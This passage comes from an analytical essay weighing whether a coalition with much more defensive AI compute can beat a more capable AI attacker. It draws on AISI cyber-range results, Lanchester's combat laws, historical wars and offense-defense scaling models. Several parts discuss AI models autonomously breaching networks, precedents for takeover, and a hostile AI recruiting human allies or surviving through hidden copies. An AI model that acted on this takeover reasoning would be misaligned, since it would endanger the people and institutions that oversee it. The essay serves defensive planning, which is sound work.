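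Someone must also be able to tell which attempts succeeded. Brown and colleagues' software faults came with automatic tests, but their mathematics problems didn't. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the mathematics problems with 100 tries and 98.4% with 10,000. When the researchers used common methods to pick one answer, such as majority voting, the best of them raised the share of correct picks only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

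When right answers are rare, most of the answers that even a good checker accepts can be wrong. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. At *p* = 0.02, a hundred tries produce on average two right answers and about one wrong answer that the checker accepts. At *p* = 0.0002, ten thousand tries also produce two right answers on average, but the checker accepts about a hundred wrong ones.

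Newer models benefit from a checker too. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models answer the same questions repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the extra answers raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, and by 9 when they didn't.

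Attackers can often easily check whether a break-in worked, because success gives them access. Defenders have no comparable test for whether a whole network is safe, although they can test whether a repair blocks a known attack. But defenders can try a thousand repairs on a copy of their own network, while every failed attack on the real network may set off an alarm. Most of the intruder's actions at Hugging Face failed, and the company's monitoring caught the intrusion.

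### Longer runs

The side with more compute can let each copy work longer instead of running more copies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested this on hacking tasks by varying how many *tokens*, or short pieces of text, a model may process. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token limit adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so a coalition with twenty times the tokens would gain about 23 points.

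Longer runs look more valuable when judged by the length of the tasks models can handle. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a hacking task the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Raising the token budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.65. For another recent model, the same raise increased it from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, which gives a *k* of 0.6. AISI found that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written, and helps little where feedback is weak.

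McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On programming and advanced mathematics, which require many steps, it added only 3 to 6 points. On those tasks, the ten runs overtook the single run only when the total budget was close to the largest tested, because with smaller budgets each short run ended before it could make useful progress.

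Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On the mathematics test, three of the more recent models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although the test had only twelve problems. A coalition with up-to-date AI should therefore usually give each copy enough compute to finish its job before adding more copies.

### When a better model wins outright

AISI's simulated company networks, called *cyber ranges*, allow a direct comparison between copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*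 If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three copies of the earlier version succeeds is 66%, slightly better than the chance for one copy of the later version. This estimate is rough because each version made only ten attempts.

Low prices help less when the gap in ability is larger. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. But DeepSeek got less far on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not among the best at hacking even when it came out. The extra runs don't help the attacker if all 71 stall at the same step.

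The sharpest difference appeared on a range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Unless Sol has a small chance of success that AISI's attempts missed, no number of Sol copies could match one copy of either Astra model there.

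Zero Energy also shows why comparing resources as a ratio can mislead. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A criminal group with access to such a model could afford many runs, and the coalition's ability to afford twenty times as many would help only if it could use the extra compute to make the attack harder. AISI's test can't show whether it could, because the network had automatic protection but no people or AI responding to the intrusion. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

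### Throughput and response time

Extra copies increase *throughput*, the amount of work an AI system finishes in a day, but they often do much less to shorten *response time*, the wait for any one result. On Zero Energy, the median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. Three copies of the older model could break into about as many networks in a month as one copy of the newer model, but each break-in would still take nearly two days.

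Running many copies against the same network gets an attacker in somewhat sooner, because only the fastest copy has to succeed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If all 12 had started together, the first success would have come almost three times sooner than in a typical run, using up to 12 times the compute.

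Adding copies of the coalition's AI does not speed up human decisions, such as an engineer's approval of an action. Suppose an incident needs 100 minutes of analysis, which the copies can divide perfectly, and then a ten-minute decision by the engineer. One copy takes 110 minutes, twenty copies take 15, and a thousand take just over 10, so the last 980 copies save less than five minutes. Computer scientists call this limit *Amdahl's law*.

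Extra copies can even lengthen the wait for a decision. If each of the thousand copies asks for one decision a day, the engineers receive about 42 requests an hour. At ten minutes per decision, keeping up would require seven engineers on duty around the clock. Hiring more engineers shortens the queue, but each decision still takes ten minutes.

The coalition could also spend its compute on faster copies. Pilz and colleagues point out that in automated trading, even a tiny speed advantage lets a trader profit from price differences before anyone else does. A faster AI would likewise help a defender whose system is allowed to act without approval, but it would help much less if most of the delay came from waiting for the engineer to approve each action.

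Research on new defences falls in between. Many experiments can run at the same time, but some have to wait for others, and researchers duplicate each other's work. Economists often model this by raising the number of researchers to a power below 1. Twenty times as many AI researchers would produce about eight times as much if the power is 0.7, and about 4.5 times as much if it is 0.5. Brown and colleagues' copies gained less than either power implies when fixing software faults. Five times the tries fixed 1.9 times as many faults, and 250 times the tries fixed 3.5 times as many. But those copies worked alone, while a research team can share what it learns.

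The table converts the measured results into values of *k*.

| Task | Increase in quantity | Result | Implied *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at Hex (Jones) | 10 times the training compute | Odds of winning about 18 times better | 1.25 |
| Length of hacking task completed (AISI) | 20 times the tokens | From about 2 hours to 14 | 0.65 |
| First break-in on Zero Energy (Engadget) | 12 copies at once | Almost three times sooner | 0.43 |
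| Software faults fixed (Brown and colleagues) | 5 times the tries | From 15.9% to 29.6% | 0.39 |
| Software faults fixed (Brown and colleagues) | 250 times the tries | From 15.9% to 56% | 0.23 |

The rows measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. For example, a success rate can't exceed 100%, which lowers *k* as the rate rises. Still, strength grew in proportion to quantity only in Hex, the case least like a cyberattack, so a coalition would be unwise to plan on a *k* of 1. At a *k* of 0.65, its twentyfold lead multiplies its strength by about seven. Restrictions halve that in the earlier example, leaving the coalition at 3.5, slightly behind the attacker's 4.

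### Playing without a knight

Chess games in which a strong program starts without one of its pieces show how large a gap in skill extra resources can cover. In 2016, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, played four games against the program Komodo, which played with small handicaps such as a missing pawn. Komodo won 2½ to 1½. In 2020, Komodo played six games without a knight against another grandmaster, David Smerdon, who won 5 to 1.

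Komodo was roughly a thousand Elo points stronger than Smerdon, though programs and people are rated on separate lists. A gap that size would make Komodo about a 300 to 1 favourite in an even game. Smerdon overcame it with an extra knight. A knight is usually counted as three points, and each side starts with 39 points of material, so his advantage was only about 8%.

Such a small advantage can be enough because the player who is ahead can increase its relative size by exchanging pieces one for one, eventually turning a lead of 39 to 36 into 9 to 6. Lanchester's equations, which military theorists use to model battles, describe a related effect. But an extra knight helps less when a player has little time to think. Versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, trained for games at a handicap, have since beaten grandmasters in fast games while a knight down. They tend to avoid exchanges and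 keep the position complicated, so that a hurried opponent makes mistakes.

A coalition has harder problems than Smerdon did, since it can't see all of its opponent's pieces and one loss may be permanent. But it can simplify the position as he could, for instance by disconnecting systems it doesn't need. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advised organizations to take their old systems offline.

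## What war shows about numbers against quality

A larger army can do better than trade losses evenly. When three soldiers fire at each enemy soldier, the larger side usually loses men more slowly, and its advantage grows as casualties mount. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester expressed this in equations in 1916, a year after M. Osipov had done much the same in Russia. According to Lanchester's equations, greater numbers can make up for a very large gap in quality, but only in some kinds of fighting.

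### Lanchester's two laws

Suppose a Blue army has *B* soldiers and a Red army has *R*. Each Blue soldier puts *β* enemies out of action per day, and each Red soldier puts *ρ* out of action. If everyone can see and shoot at any enemy, then

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -\rho R, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -\beta B$$

Multiply the first equation by *βB* and the second by *ρR*. Both right-hand sides become −*βρBR*, so the left-hand sides must be equal too:

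$$\beta B\,\frac{dB}{dt} = \rho R\,\frac{dR}{dt}$$

Integrating gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

$$\beta B^2 - \rho R^2 = \text{constant}$$

If it is positive, Red runs out of soldiers first, and if it is negative, Blue does. An army's strength is therefore its soldiers' effectiveness times the square of their number, which theorists call the *square law*. An army with three times as many soldiers can match one whose soldiers are nine times as effective. The square law corresponds to *k* = 2 in the bookkeeping inequality, so a coalition with twenty times the attacker's numbers and equal effectiveness would have 400 times the attacker's strength.

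The law holds only if the larger army can use all its soldiers at once. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the example of an army that outnumbers its enemy two to one but whose soldiers are only a third as effective. If the larger army fights as a whole, it wins with half its soldiers left. If the smaller army can fight the larger army's two halves one after the other, it wins both battles with nearly 60% of its force left. In general, an enemy that can split an army into *N* equal parts and fight them one at a time divides that army's strength by *N*.

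In Taylor's theorem, the majority splits into groups that are each as large as the minority. Suppose a twentyfold majority of equal quality split this way in a Lanchester battle, and the attacking minority met the groups one at a time. The attacker and the first group would destroy each other, so the majority would lose 5% of its force. If the whole majority fought together, it would lose only about 0.1%. A majority that can concentrate its force may therefore do better than one that follows Taylor's strategy.

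Numbers count for less when soldiers fire into an area without seeing individual targets. A larger army fires more shots, but it also gives the enemy more to hit. Each side's losses then depend on both armies' numbers:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -\rho BR, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -\beta BR$$

Dividing one equation by the other leaves *dB*/*dR* = *ρ*/*β*, so the constant quantity is now

$$\beta B - \rho R$$

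Under this *linear law*, having three times as many soldiers offsets only a threefold disadvantage in quality. The law also applies to single combat, where the extra soldiers have to wait behind those who are fighting. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out that a modest increase in numbers can make up for poor fighting skill under the square law but not under the linear one.

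### An enemy that hides

Guerrillas can see the soldiers they ambush, while the soldiers fire back into a forest. S. J. Deitchman adapted Lanchester's equations to this situation in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962). If Blue is now the regular army and Red the guerrillas, the regulars suffer aimed fire and the guerrillas suffer unaimed fire:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -\rho R, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -\beta BR$$

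The constant quantity, which *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) also gives, is

$$\beta B^2 - 2\rho R$$

The regulars still benefit from the square of their numbers, but *β* is now tiny, because it measures how often a shot into the forest hits any particular guerrilla. Suppose 100 guerrillas fight equally well-armed regulars, whose blind fire is at first 2% as effective as aimed fire. The regulars need 1,000 men, or ten to one, to break even. They need only five to one if better sensors raise that initial effectiveness to 8%, but twenty to one if it is 0.5%.

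Deitchman concluded that guerrillas can beat regulars who have more troops and better weapons. He thought the regulars could win by choosing suitable weapons, tactics and group sizes, but that it would be extremely hard to reduce the high ratios of regulars to guerrillas needed in recent wars. In the equations, blind fire hits guerrillas more slowly as their numbers fall, so the regulars get ever closer to eliminating them without quite doing so.

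Skill can produce a similar effect without concealment. MacKay models a few superior units surrounded by so many targets that they never have to search for one, while the larger side can't get enough of its soldiers into range. If the larger side has twenty times the numbers and the smaller side has a hundred times the quality, the square law gives the larger side a strength of 400 against 100 and an easy win. But in MacKay's model, the larger side has lost about 92% of its force by the time the smaller side has lost half.

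An AI contest probably starts closest to Deitchman's version. The attacker knows which hospital or substation it is attacking, but the defenders don't know which of their millions of computers it is using. Copies of the coalition's AI that guard other networks take no part in the fight, like the half of a divided army that is still waiting for battle. Once the defenders find the intruder, any number of copies can examine the affected machines and block its routes out, which is closer to aimed fire. Better detection could therefore help the coalition more than additional copies would.

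A coalition could also surround its real systems with cheap decoys to draw attacks away from them. MacKay shows that when an army has good and bad soldiers and the enemy can't tell them apart, its strength is their average effectiveness times the square of their total number. Adding ten soldiers of one-tenth the quality to ten good ones more than doubles the army's strength, mainly because the enemy wastes shots on the weak ones. Decoys lose this benefit if the attacker can recognize them.

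### Testing the laws on real battles

The best evidence for the square law comes from Iwo Jima, the Japanese island that American forces attacked in February 1945. Engel fitted the equations to American troop numbers during the battle in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954). About 73,000 Americans landed over the first week to fight 21,500 Japanese, a ratio of 3.4 to one. In Engel's fit, each defender was about five times as effective as each attacker. The square of 3.4 is about 11.5, which is more than five, so the Americans' numbers outweighed the defenders' greater effectiveness.

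Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, repeated the work with modern computers and found that the square law matched the American figures almost perfectly, but that the linear law also came close. The defenders appear five times as effective as the attackers under the square law, but only about equally effective under the linear law. There are no daily figures for Japanese losses that could settle which law is right.

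Later researchers had daily records from both sides for Kursk, the 1943 battle between German and Soviet forces, and for the 1944 German offensive in the Ardennes. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, tried the square law, the linear law and a *logarithmic law*, under which an army's losses depend only on its own size. None fitted well or consistently did better than the others.

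The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in the data that a law explains, where 1 is a perfect fit. The Kursk figures come from studies summarized in *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010).

| Law | Iwo Jima, American troop numbers | Kursk, whole forces | Kursk, only troops in action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.994 | about 0.1 | 0.289 |
| Linear | 0.903 | about 0.1 | 0.622 |
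| Logarithmic | 0.941 | about 0.1 | 0.535 |

The Iwo Jima scores overstate how well all three laws fit, because Stymfal compared the laws with the number of troops still in action, which changes smoothly from day to day. The Kursk studies tried to predict losses instead. Splitting Kursk into four phases raised every law's score to about 0.8, but assuming that losses stayed at the average within each phase gave the same score, so Lanchester's equations did not improve the fit.

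Pincombe and colleagues found that each side's losses at Kursk rose and fell with its own numbers more than with the enemy's. They also found that, from the fourth day to the fourteenth, the number of German soldiers was unrelated to the weight of small-arms ammunition they used. A count of AI copies could mislead in the same way if many of them are waiting for approval or guarding networks that nobody attacks.

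In the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), the military historian Christopher Lawrence lists nine tests since 1975 that used data from land battles, and says that none established the square law or, really, the linear one. His list starts too late to include Engel's test. MacKay defends the square law as an aid to thought but doubts that it could ever pass such tests, because it assumes constant, indiscriminate slaughter, and people are unlikely to keep accurate records in those conditions.

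A more flexible version lets the data decide how much numbers matter. MacKay mentions an analysis of a range of battles by Dean Hartley in which an army's losses grew with the enemy's numbers to the power 0.45 and its own to the power 0.75. Solving those equations gives

$$k = 1 + 0.45 - 0.75 = 0.7$$

This exponent is close to the 0.65 that AISI's results imply for AI hacking tasks, but the two figures measure such different things that the similarity is probably a coincidence. At *k* = 0.7, the restricted coalition in the earlier example would be about evenly matched with its attacker. But other battles have produced very different exponents, so 0.7 is a poor guide to any particular fight.

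### Out-producing the enemy

Over a long war, factories can matter more than the number of soldiers in any one battle. In *The Economics of World War II* (1998), the economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that the Allies' combined economic output was about twice the Axis powers' in 1942 and about three times in 1944. He argues that the Axis won its early victories because its armies were better prepared, and that the Allies' larger economies began to make a difference once the Axis had failed to win quickly.

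Weapons production shows a similar gap. In 1944 the United States built about 96,000 aircraft, the Soviet Union 40,000 and Britain 26,000. Germany built about 40,000 and Japan 28,000, so the three Allies outproduced them by about 2.4 to one. The Americans also built about 49,000 Sherman tanks during the war, while Germany built fewer than 1,400 of its heavier and better-armed Tiger I. Most German tanks were not Tigers, but a German crew with a superior tank could still expect to face many Shermans.

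Richard Overy's *Why the Allies Won* (1995) argues that superior resources alone did not win the war. The Allies first had to turn those resources into effective forces, which took organization, better tactics, sound leadership and the will to continue. The Soviet Union is the best example. By Harrison's estimates, its economy in 1942 was only about two-thirds the size of Germany's, yet it built more than twice as many tanks. A coalition that owns most of the world's chips could likewise field less defensive AI than a poorer opponent that commits all its resources to the fight.

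Phillips O'Brien argues in *How the War Was Won* (2015) that Allied air and sea power won the war largely by destroying German and Japanese equipment before it could fight, or by preventing its production. Bombers hit factories and fuel plants, and submarines sank the ships that carried Japan's oil. He points out that the tanks Germany lost in even the largest land battles were a small part of what it made in a year, and that Germany and Japan put far more of their effort into aircraft, ships and air defence than into tanks.

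Overy and O'Brien disagree about how much the great land battles mattered, but on both accounts a simple ratio of output looks inadequate to explain the war's outcome. O'Brien's account is especially relevant to AI because an attacker's models need electricity, computers and network connections, and a coalition might do more by cutting these off than by fighting the models one at a time. The attacker can also target the coalition's supplies, which are much easier to find.

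### France in 1940

The Allies' larger economies did not save France. When Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, France and its allies had more tanks and guns, and they could draw on the British and French empires. German armour crossed the Meuse near Sedan three days later, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. Britain was still far from fully mobilized, and the United States and the Soviet Union had not yet entered the war against Germany.

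Germany had concentrated its armour where the French line was weak, and France had already sent its strongest mobile reserve, the Seventh Army, towards the Netherlands. MacKay recounts that when Churchill visited the French headquarters and asked where the strategic reserve was, he was told "aucune" (none). Lanchester's equations do not include reserves, but a reserve would have allowed the French to use their numbers where the line was weak.

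Britain had the Channel and a strong air force and navy, so it survived long enough for the larger coalition to form. If Germany had defeated Britain in six weeks, as it did France, American shipyards might have mattered much less. A coalition defending itself against AI would need similar protection, such as isolated backups that let a power company keep working after losing its main systems.

### When the gap in quality is too wide

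On 26 February 1991, American armour fought Iraq's Republican Guard at 73 Easting, a map line in the desert. One American troop with nine tanks and about a dozen lighter armoured vehicles destroyed nearly thirty Iraqi tanks in 23 minutes and lost none of its own. Its crews had thermal sights that worked through a sandstorm and guns that could hit targets at long range.

Stephen Biddle, a specialist in military strategy, argues in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that this result depended on serious Iraqi mistakes as well as American technology, which was devastating because it let a skilled army punish the errors of an unskilled one. The Iraqis had piled up sand around their vehicles, which showed the Americans where to aim without stopping their shells, and their outposts gave too little warning. Biddle examined computer simulations of the battle with some of these conditions changed. When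 the Iraqis avoided their mistakes, simulated American losses rose sharply even though the Americans had the same equipment.

A coalition whose AI is somewhat worse than the attacker's may therefore not need to close the gap if it can avoid the mistakes a better AI would exploit, for example by removing old systems and checking who has access to what. The break-ins on AISI's Zero Energy range don't disprove this, because nobody was defending that network and Biddle's argument depends on competent defenders who respond.

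The Spanish conquest of the Americas looks like an even clearer victory of quality over numbers. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) argues that a small group with modest advantages in technology and experience can sometimes take over a much larger society, so an AI might not need overwhelming superiority either.

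Critics reply that Cortés did not win with only 500 men. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital in June 1520 and killed many of his soldiers. When he returned to besiege it, he had tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population. Pizarro arrived in Peru after an epidemic and a civil war. In Lanchester's terms, Cortés started with a small force of better quality and gained numbers through his allies.

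*Precedents for the Unprecedented* accounts for the allies and the epidemic, but treats them as opportunities that a better strategist would use. An AI might similarly find people with grievances and offer them money or weapons. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about allies, but it means the coalition has to worry about defection, because the size of its majority depends on how many groups would rather stay than join the attacker.

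Disease is less of a problem for Kokotajlo's third example. Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early sixteenth century, and smallpox, already common there, gave him no comparable help. But he took ports that controlled trade and did not conquer the societies behind them. All three cases are also famous because they succeeded, so they show that an outnumbered attacker can win but not how often. Pánfilo de Narváez, by contrast, led about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and only four of his expedition eventually reached Mexico.

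### Cheap drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made numbers important again, even against expensive equipment. Ukrainian officials say the country built more than two million drones in 2024. Many were small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using a camera. These cost a few hundred dollars each, while a modern tank costs millions. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

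They also reported that 60–80% of these small Ukrainian attack drones failed to reach their targets. If each drone has a 70% chance of failing, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 97%, and ten drones at $500 each cost $5,000. But most hits on armoured vehicles did not destroy them, so crews often needed several more drones or artillery support.

Failures are not always independent, either. A radio jammer can bring down every drone on the same frequency, in which case sending more drones achieves little. Russia and Ukraine both responded by building drones that trail a long optical fibre and need no radio link. Refusals pose the same problem, since every copy of a model shares them.

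Cheap weapons don't always favour the side with more resources. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack bombers at several air bases. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Russia's larger economy did little to protect it from a surprise attack, but Russia could absorb the loss and keep fighting.

### Where soldiers and copies of an AI differ

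The larger sides that won had survived the first attack and had time to mobilize. They could also use their numbers where it mattered, and the enemy's advantage in quality was not too large. A coalition defending itself with AI would need the same conditions, but some would be easier to meet than in 1940 and others harder.

Computing power could be mobilized much faster than an army. The United States took years to convert its factories and train millions of soldiers, whereas a cloud company can move existing chips from paying customers to defence within hours if its owners and contracts allow it. Building new chips and power stations would still take years. An attack may also be over in minutes, before the existing chips can be moved.

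Concentrating forces is also easier with AI, because copies don't have to travel to where they're needed. A coalition could assign ten thousand of them to one hospital's network as soon as it detected an intruder. But the hospital may belong to a company or country that doesn't want the coalition's AI inside its systems, and agreeing on access during an attack would waste the time saved.

A developer can quickly improve every copy of a model with one update, while an army can't improve every soldier's aim with one order. An attacker who steals the improved model gets the same benefit. Copies also share weaknesses more than soldiers do. If a deceptive message fools one copy, it may fool them all, and Lanchester's equations would then greatly overstate their strength.

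The largest difference is that Lanchester's armies shrink until one is gone, whereas an AI that loses a copy can start another from the same file if it has a computer to run it on. Shutting down copies therefore achieves little unless the defenders also take away the attacker's computers, accounts or electricity. One side can also gain computers by stealing them from the other, much as Cortés gained allies among the Aztecs' subjects and neighbours. A defeated army usually surrenders long before its last soldier dies, but a single hidden copy of a hostile AI could restart the conflict.

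## Whether extra resources help the defender more than the attacker

An AI that loses a copy can start another, so both sides in an AI conflict could keep adding resources for a long time. If both double their resources, one side may still gain even though the ratio between them stays the same. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that joint growth often helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call *offensive-then-defensive scaling*. In the bookkeeping inequality, the attacker's advantage *a* is a fixed number, but on their account it changes with the amount of resources the two sides have already committed.

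### Covering the gaps

A wall along half a border does little good, because attackers can walk round it. Doubling the budget completes the wall and much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line covered only part of its eastern border, apparently partly because of cost, and in 1940 the Germans went round it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

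They illustrate this with a model of an invasion across a border with ten crossing points, each with room for at most 1,000 soldiers from each side. To break through at a crossing point, the attacker needs more than twice as many soldiers there as the defender. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own.

- With 1,000 soldiers each, the attacker sends everyone to one point, where it meets 100 defenders. It loses 200 soldiers and gets 800 through.
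- With 3,000 each, it attacks three points with 300 defenders apiece and gets 1,200 through.
- With 5,000 each, there are 500 defenders at every point. The attacker can't bring more than 1,000 soldiers against any of them, so nobody gets through.

The same pattern appears in their model of *zero-days*, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender independently finds *D* and repairs them all. The attacker can then expect to have this many usable flaws:

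$$S = A\left(1 - \frac{D}{N}\right)$$

If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has on average 9 it can use. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, falls to 9 if each finds 90, and reaches zero if the defender finds them all. If the defender always finds twenty times as many flaws as the attacker, the danger still rises before it falls, but the attacker never has more than 1.25 usable flaws on average, compared with a peak of 25 when both sides find the same number.

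The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. New flaws would help the attacker. But if both sides search with similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- Full protection of a weak point stops attacks there.
- With enough money, the defender can fully protect every weak point.
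- At lower levels of spending, the attacker can find points with too little protection.
- The attack fails if it fails everywhere, but a breach at even one point does real damage.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and interfere with each other when there are too many. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, about 9% of the missiles get through. The ship can then expect roughly one missile to hit it in an attack of ten, and nine in an attack of a hundred, so growth on both sides helps the attacker. But if the defender doubles its interceptors and the attacker adds no missiles, fewer than 1% get through. A richer coalition can therefore benefit from widening its lead even where growth on both sides would hurt it.

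It may be easier to defend against drones with other drones, since the defending drones can hover around a target and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, but far from certain, that large enough defensive swarms would eventually win.

### A hundred targets

The second condition is hard to meet when there are many targets. If a coalition has 100 hospitals and power companies, each with an independent 1% risk of a successful attack in a year, the chance that all of them get through the year safely is only 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, the coalition would have to cut the risk at each target from 1% to 0.01%.

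Growth makes it harder to protect the whole coalition, because new members bring new targets as well as money. If the coalition doubles to 200 equally secure targets, the chance that none is breached falls to 13%.

Nobody has measured how quickly spending reduces these risks. If doubling the spending on a target halved its risk, a twentyfold budget would cut each target's risk from 1% to 0.05%, and all 100 targets would hold 95% of the time. The coalition may get similar results for less money by concentrating on shared repairs and recovery.

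Defenders have to write a repair only once for software that every target uses. If such repairs remove half the risk at each target, the chance that all 100 hold rises to 61%. Cybersecurity Dive reports that suppliers of infrastructure equipment routinely build on the same open-source software, so repairs can benefit even suppliers that never deal with the researchers who find the flaws. The same dependence helps attackers until everyone has installed the repair. In *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, Higgins describes a flaw in the programming language PHP that put large parts of the web at risk.

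Recovery reduces the lasting damage from a successful attack. If the coalition can restore nine in ten breached targets before the damage becomes permanent, the risk of a lasting loss falls to 0.1% per target.

| Change | Risk of lasting loss per target | Chance of no lasting loss among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| Shared repairs remove half the risk | 0.5% | 61% |
| Recovery saves nine in ten breached targets | 0.1% | 90% |
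| Both | 0.05% | 95% |

These figures are illustrative. A rich coalition can prepare for recovery by paying for backups, spare equipment and practice, but recovery cannot reverse deaths.

Isolation limits how far an attack can spread. If a break-in at any one target gives access to all the others, the coalition has a 63% chance of losing all 100, for an average loss of 63. If no break-in can spread, it loses one on average. Isolation takes up engineers' time and reduces convenience more than it uses compute, though AI can look for connections that nobody needs.

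The same idea works inside a single program. According to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, Anthropic used Claude to look for code that was unnecessarily exposed to outsiders. After Anthropic reported what it found in OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access, the developers put about 20% of the exposed code out of reach of users who hadn't logged in. Those users can no longer exploit flaws in that code, including any that attackers know about and the developers don't.

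### Automated repair under test

Shared repairs depend on finding flaws and fixing them quickly. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested whether AI could do both in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Working without human help, the finalists' systems found 54 (86%) of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted in programs and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws.

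DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including proof that a flaw exists or an assessment of someone else's warning. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 patches. The cost per patch is high partly because seven teams were searching the same programs.

More money might not have helped much. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that each of the seven teams had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for using AI models. Together they spent less than 40% of this money, so a shortage of compute probably doesn't explain why 20 planted flaws remained unpatched.

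The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Healthcare organizations take an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, according to an official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, and other sectors take 60 to 90 days. The contest left out most of the work done in that time, such as testing a patch on old or unusual equipment and finding a time to install it. Ten times the compute could save at most 45 minutes in writing the patch, though it might also speed up some of the testing.

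DARPA then offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to use their systems on real software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000. Theori, which came third in the contest, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that the biggest obstacle was bureaucracy, since even interested organizations often couldn't get permission to use the AI.

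### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organizations use Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws while the public had no access to the model. In June, Anthropic announced that about 150 more organizations would join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this raises *D* while *A* is still low, so defenders can avoid some of the dangerous middle stage.

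Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month the company and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Firms that own their code can often fix it quickly. Customers of another Anthropic service patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale.

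Open-source software has been much slower to benefit, because volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of flaws found in its search of open-source projects, including those found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The table shows the count on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
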